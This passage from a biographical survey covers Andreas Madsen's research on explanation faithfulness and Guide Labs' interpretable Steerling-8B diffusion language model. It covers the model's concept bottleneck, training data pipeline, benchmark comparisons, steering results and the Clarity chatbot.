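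*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) raises a more serious problem. It analyses eight ways of measuring faithfulness and argues that the concept they share is not fully specified, which leaves researchers with real choices about how to define it. Madsen's approach depends on one such choice, the assumption that masking important words should reduce the model's performance. An explanation that is optimal by this standard could do badly by another. The position paper proposes that researchers adopt a specific, measurable definition for each type of explanation, which would make the choice explicit but would not show that it was right.

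Madsen and colleagues call the new paradigms "first and foremost, just ideas". They also set aside the question of whether people can understand an explanation, which a faithfulness score does not measure. The experimental support is narrow, since Madsen demonstrated faithfulness measurable models with importance measures on classification tasks, using two sizes of RoBERTa, the larger with 355 million parameters. The results are good evidence that the idea can work, but they don't show whether it would work for a large chat model. The thesis suggests that future research extend masking to models that generate text.

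Madsen completed the thesis in November 2024. It concludes that by default, faithfulness depends on the model and the task, but a small change in training can alter this. Amal Zouaq chaired the examining jury, which included both supervisors and Christopher Pal. The external examiner was Marco Tulio Ribeiro, a co-creator of LIME, one of the best-known post-hoc methods.

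## Guide Labs and the Steerling language model, 2025 to 2026

On 7 February 2025, Madsen announced that he had joined Guide Labs after his PhD. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that took the company into its winter 2024 programme, lists it as a team of nine in San Francisco, founded in 2023. By December 2025 the company had raised $9 million in a funding round led by Initialized Capital, as Chowdhry reported in *Guide Labs* (2025).

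Madsen is a founding research scientist at Guide Labs, according to his post of 18 June 2026 on the company's website. The latest evidence of his work there is an August 2026 research paper that lists him as an author. The company was still publishing in late October.

Co-founder Julius Adebayo runs the company. In *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024), he argues that reverse engineering trained models has produced plausible explanations but not systems people can reliably steer. The essay, which Guide Labs revised in March 2026, describes a test in which popular explanation methods still produced sensible-looking pictures after the last layer of an image model was randomized. Madsen has made a similar complaint about post-hoc explanations, and the company lists two of his doctoral papers among its team's earlier work.

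### Two conditions for a faithful explanation

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The authors appear in alphabetical order, except for Adebayo, who is last, so Madsen's position as first author doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

They define a faithful explanation by two conditions. Agreement means that the explanation's scores predict what happens when someone changes the model or its input:

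|observed change in the output − change the explanation predicts| ≤ a chosen tolerance

If an explanation gives a word a score of 2, removing the word should lower the model's score for its answer by about 2. A gradient can fail this condition because it describes the effect of a tiny change, while removing a word is a large one. Validity means that training has prepared the model for the kind of change being made. Hiding words from an ordinary model fails the validity condition, which is the out-of-distribution problem that much of Madsen's doctorate dealt with.

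An explanation can therefore be faithful only for certain changes. An explanation that correctly predicts the effect of deleting a word may be useless for predicting the effect of rewording the sentence.

### Writing by filling in blanks

Most language models generate text from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and lack the mask symbol that Madsen's method needs. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which is trained to restore text after a varying share of its tokens has been masked.

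Steerling generates text in blocks, each of which starts as 64 mask symbols. It makes a prediction for every mask, keeps the prediction with the highest confidence, and repeats this until the block is full, then moves to the next block. Each token can draw on every token in its own block and in earlier blocks, but not on later blocks. This lets the model reuse its calculations for finished text, which a standard diffusion model cannot do.

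The paper credits Madsen's earlier method of masking during fine-tuning and extends it to all of training. The connection is clearest in the last stage, when the model learns to follow instructions. The team largely copied the recipe of LLaDA, an earlier diffusion model that masks only the answer at this stage, but they also masked the user's question so that people could later blank out words in it without giving the model an unfamiliar input.

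### Predictions as sums of concepts

A language model normally turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and calculates a score for each possible token from it. Steerling has a concept bottleneck between these two steps, which rebuilds the hidden state as a sum:

hidden state = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known concepts come from a library of 33,732 named topics, styles and other labels. The unknown concepts, about three times as many, are patterns that the model finds for itself and nobody has named. The remainder is whatever the concepts miss. The last step involves only multiplication and addition, so each token's score splits in the same way:

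token score = contributions of known concepts + contributions of unknown concepts + contribution of the remainder

If "lion" has a score of 10 and a wildlife concept contributes 4 of it, removing that contribution at this point lowers the score to exactly 6. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to any one prediction.

The guarantee covers only this last step. It does not explain why the model activated the wildlife concept, because that happens in the ordinary network underneath. The concept module has only 4% of the parameters. Madsen and colleagues say that they do not claim the entire model is understandable.

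The names come from an automated system called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, software clustered the tags, and the language model named each cluster. The team then asked people to rate how well names fitted the words most typical of a concept. Machine-written names scored 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people scored 3.50, though the comparison covered only 34 concepts. In an earlier round, 17% of responses rated the typical words as incoherent or noisy.

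The paper also reports a "concept contribution" of 0.876 before instruction tuning, which means that nearly 88% of the total size of the contributions comes from concepts. This figure includes the unknown concepts, so it is not the share that people can understand. The team notes that dropping the remainder would raise the figure to 100% by construction, but this would not make the unknown concepts easier to understand.

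### Tracing an answer to its sources

Steerling uses integrated gradient, with the mask symbol as the empty input, to find which words in a prompt mattered. Madsen had tested this method among other importance measures in his doctorate. The mask works much better as an empty input here than in an ordinary model, because Steerling has learned what it means. But the method also takes gradients at blends of a mask and a word, which do not occur in normal training. The paper's four measures of interpretability all concern the concept module, so they do not show whether these word scores are faithful. This is worth checking because integrated gradient was sometimes worse than random in Madsen's earlier results.

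Steerling can also retrieve passages from its training data that resemble its output. These passages are useful leads for someone checking a claim, but the team calls the link similarity and not causation. A passage might closely resemble an answer without having influenced it. The comparison is also indirect, because a different model produced the stored representations of the 11 billion training passages. A small additional network translates Steerling's internal state into that format before the search.

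### Feeding the model its data

Guide Labs' *Making a Dataloader for Scale and Flexibility Without Compromises* (Madsen, 2026) describes the program that delivered text to the processors during Steerling's training. Madsen is the only named author, although he writes "we" throughout. Existing programs could deliver a continuous stream of tokens or separate documents, but training Steerling also required the concept labels for each short passage.

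The program has to shuffle the data and still use every passage exactly once in each round. Madsen's example has 268 million passages, and calculating a shuffled list of them takes about a minute and a gigabyte of memory. His solution was a Feistel network, a technique from cryptography that calculates any passage's new position when it is needed. It splits the position, written as a binary number, into a left half L and a right half R, and repeats two steps:

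new L = R

new R = L XOR F(R, key)

F scrambles the digits, and XOR combines two binary numbers so that a second XOR with the same number restores the original. Every step is therefore reversible, so two passages can never land in the same position. Each processor can determine its share of the data without communicating with the others, and training can resume at the right place after a crash.

Better ways of reading the files raised the speed in one test from 45 to 6,508 batches per second. The concept training depended on this work, which is closer to Madsen's earlier work on Node.js than to his thesis.

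### How capable is Steerling?

Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.2 trillion tokens, which took 320 processors about 21 days, and then on another 150 billion tokens. The company tested the model itself and took the rival models' scores from published reports. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary on the company's website, gives the approximate computing power used for each model.

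| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling | Average before instruction tuning | Average after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5× | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

The two averages use different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column. The paper's statement that Steerling comes within about 10% of its peers refers to the six-peer average of 57.8. Steerling is 23% below OLMo 2, the best of the six. After instruction tuning, it is 26% below the average of the five peers compared. All of these models are small and far behind the best of 2026.

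The paper also says that Steerling outperforms models trained on comparable budgets. This is true of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek but not of LLaDA, which used about as much compute as those two and scored ten points higher than Steerling. LLaDA is probably the fairest comparison, since it is also a diffusion model. Steerling's lead over LLaMA2 depends on one school mathematics test, on which Steerling scored 44.4 and LLaMA2 scored 13.1. LLaMA2 has the higher average on the other six tests.

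These models differ in too many ways to show how much the concept module reduces performance, so the team trained small models with and without it on the same data, across three orders of magnitude of compute. They tested both left-to-right and diffusion models. In the diffusion models, prediction error fell roughly in proportion to compute^−0.053 without concepts and compute^−0.072 with them. The steeper fall suggests that the loss in performance does not grow with scale.

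The team warns that the smallest models exaggerate the effect, because the concept module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters. The company's description of a "small constant gap" therefore simplifies the data. The study also has no 8-billion-parameter version of Steerling without concepts, so the gap at full size remains an extrapolation. The team predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling, fairly close to the actual 2.72.

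The paper's most surprising result is that all four interpretability measures improved with compute in the small models. Steerling came close to the forecast on three of them. The fourth is how much the known and unknown concepts overlap, and lower is better. Steerling scored 1.55, which was better than the 2.16 that the team forecast from compute alone. But it was much worse than the 0.62 from a second forecast, which treated model size and amount of data separately and fitted the small models better.

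### What went wrong in training

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge several problems with the first stage of training. They gradually raised the share of masked tokens towards 80%, which left the model with too little context. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked about halfway through and then fell by roughly a quarter. The data contained too little mathematics and code. Late in training, the known and unknown concepts began to overlap more.

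The model also responded poorly to steering, which means strengthening or weakening a concept to change what the model writes. Roughly a third of the less common concepts never activated at any strength. The team concluded that the model had never seen such interventions in training, so steering broke their validity condition.

Training on the extra 150 billion tokens repaired much of this, raising the MMLU score from 29.8 to 46.4 and the school mathematics score from 14.0 to 44.4. The team also trained the model to respond to steering. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the presence of a concept with the quality of the text, steering improved from 1.020 to 1.148. Asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 1.156 before the extra training, so there is little evidence yet that strengthening a concept works better than asking for it. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' release announcement,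 makes the far more ambitious claim that steering can replace thousands of safety training examples.

### Clarity and the problem of misleading labels

On 3 June 2026 Guide Labs launched Clarity, a chatbot based on the instruction-tuned Steerling, as an invitation-only research preview. Users can see the concepts behind each part of an answer, look up similar training passages and steer the model. The launch version lacked the feature closest to Madsen's doctoral work, which is showing which words in the prompt mattered.

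The company concedes that rewording a prompt can often strengthen a concept just as well, and sees more value in suppression. In its example, Clarity describes a computer scientist as a man. Suppressing a concept called "Person-Role Nouns" makes the description gender neutral, and the company says this gives more confidence in using the chatbot for hiring. But the example shows only a change in wording, which doesn't justify that confidence, because a model can avoid "he" and still rank women lower.

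The model has received little outside scrutiny. One undated forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, responds to the company's blog without testing the model. Its author worries that training concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. The design largely addresses this concern because the concepts are part of the sum that produces every output.

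A related worry, which is harder to dismiss, is that a concept may carry information its name does not reveal. In the paper's example, a concept labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. Its contribution to the output would be exactly right, but its name would be misleading. A recruiter who saw "sports" as the reason for a low score would miss the bias, much as in the chess club example from Madsen's thesis. The team trains the model to limit such leakage but does not claim to have eliminated it.

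### How far this follows from the thesis

One of the thesis's main ideas was masked causal language models, which would generate text from left to right but be trained on masked inputs. Steerling does something similar, though it works left to right only between blocks. However, its concept bottleneck restricts the architecture to make the model explainable, and another main idea of the thesis was to avoid such restrictions. This comparison is an inference from the two texts, not Madsen's own account.

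Under the 2026 paper's definition, a model is "inherently interpretable" if its training produces faithful explanations of a specified kind. Both masked training and a concept bottleneck can meet this definition, which makes the difference look smaller.

Madsen's earlier objections to explainable architectures still apply in part. Steerling avoids the weakness of simple models by keeping a large ordinary network underneath, but its concepts do not explain that network.
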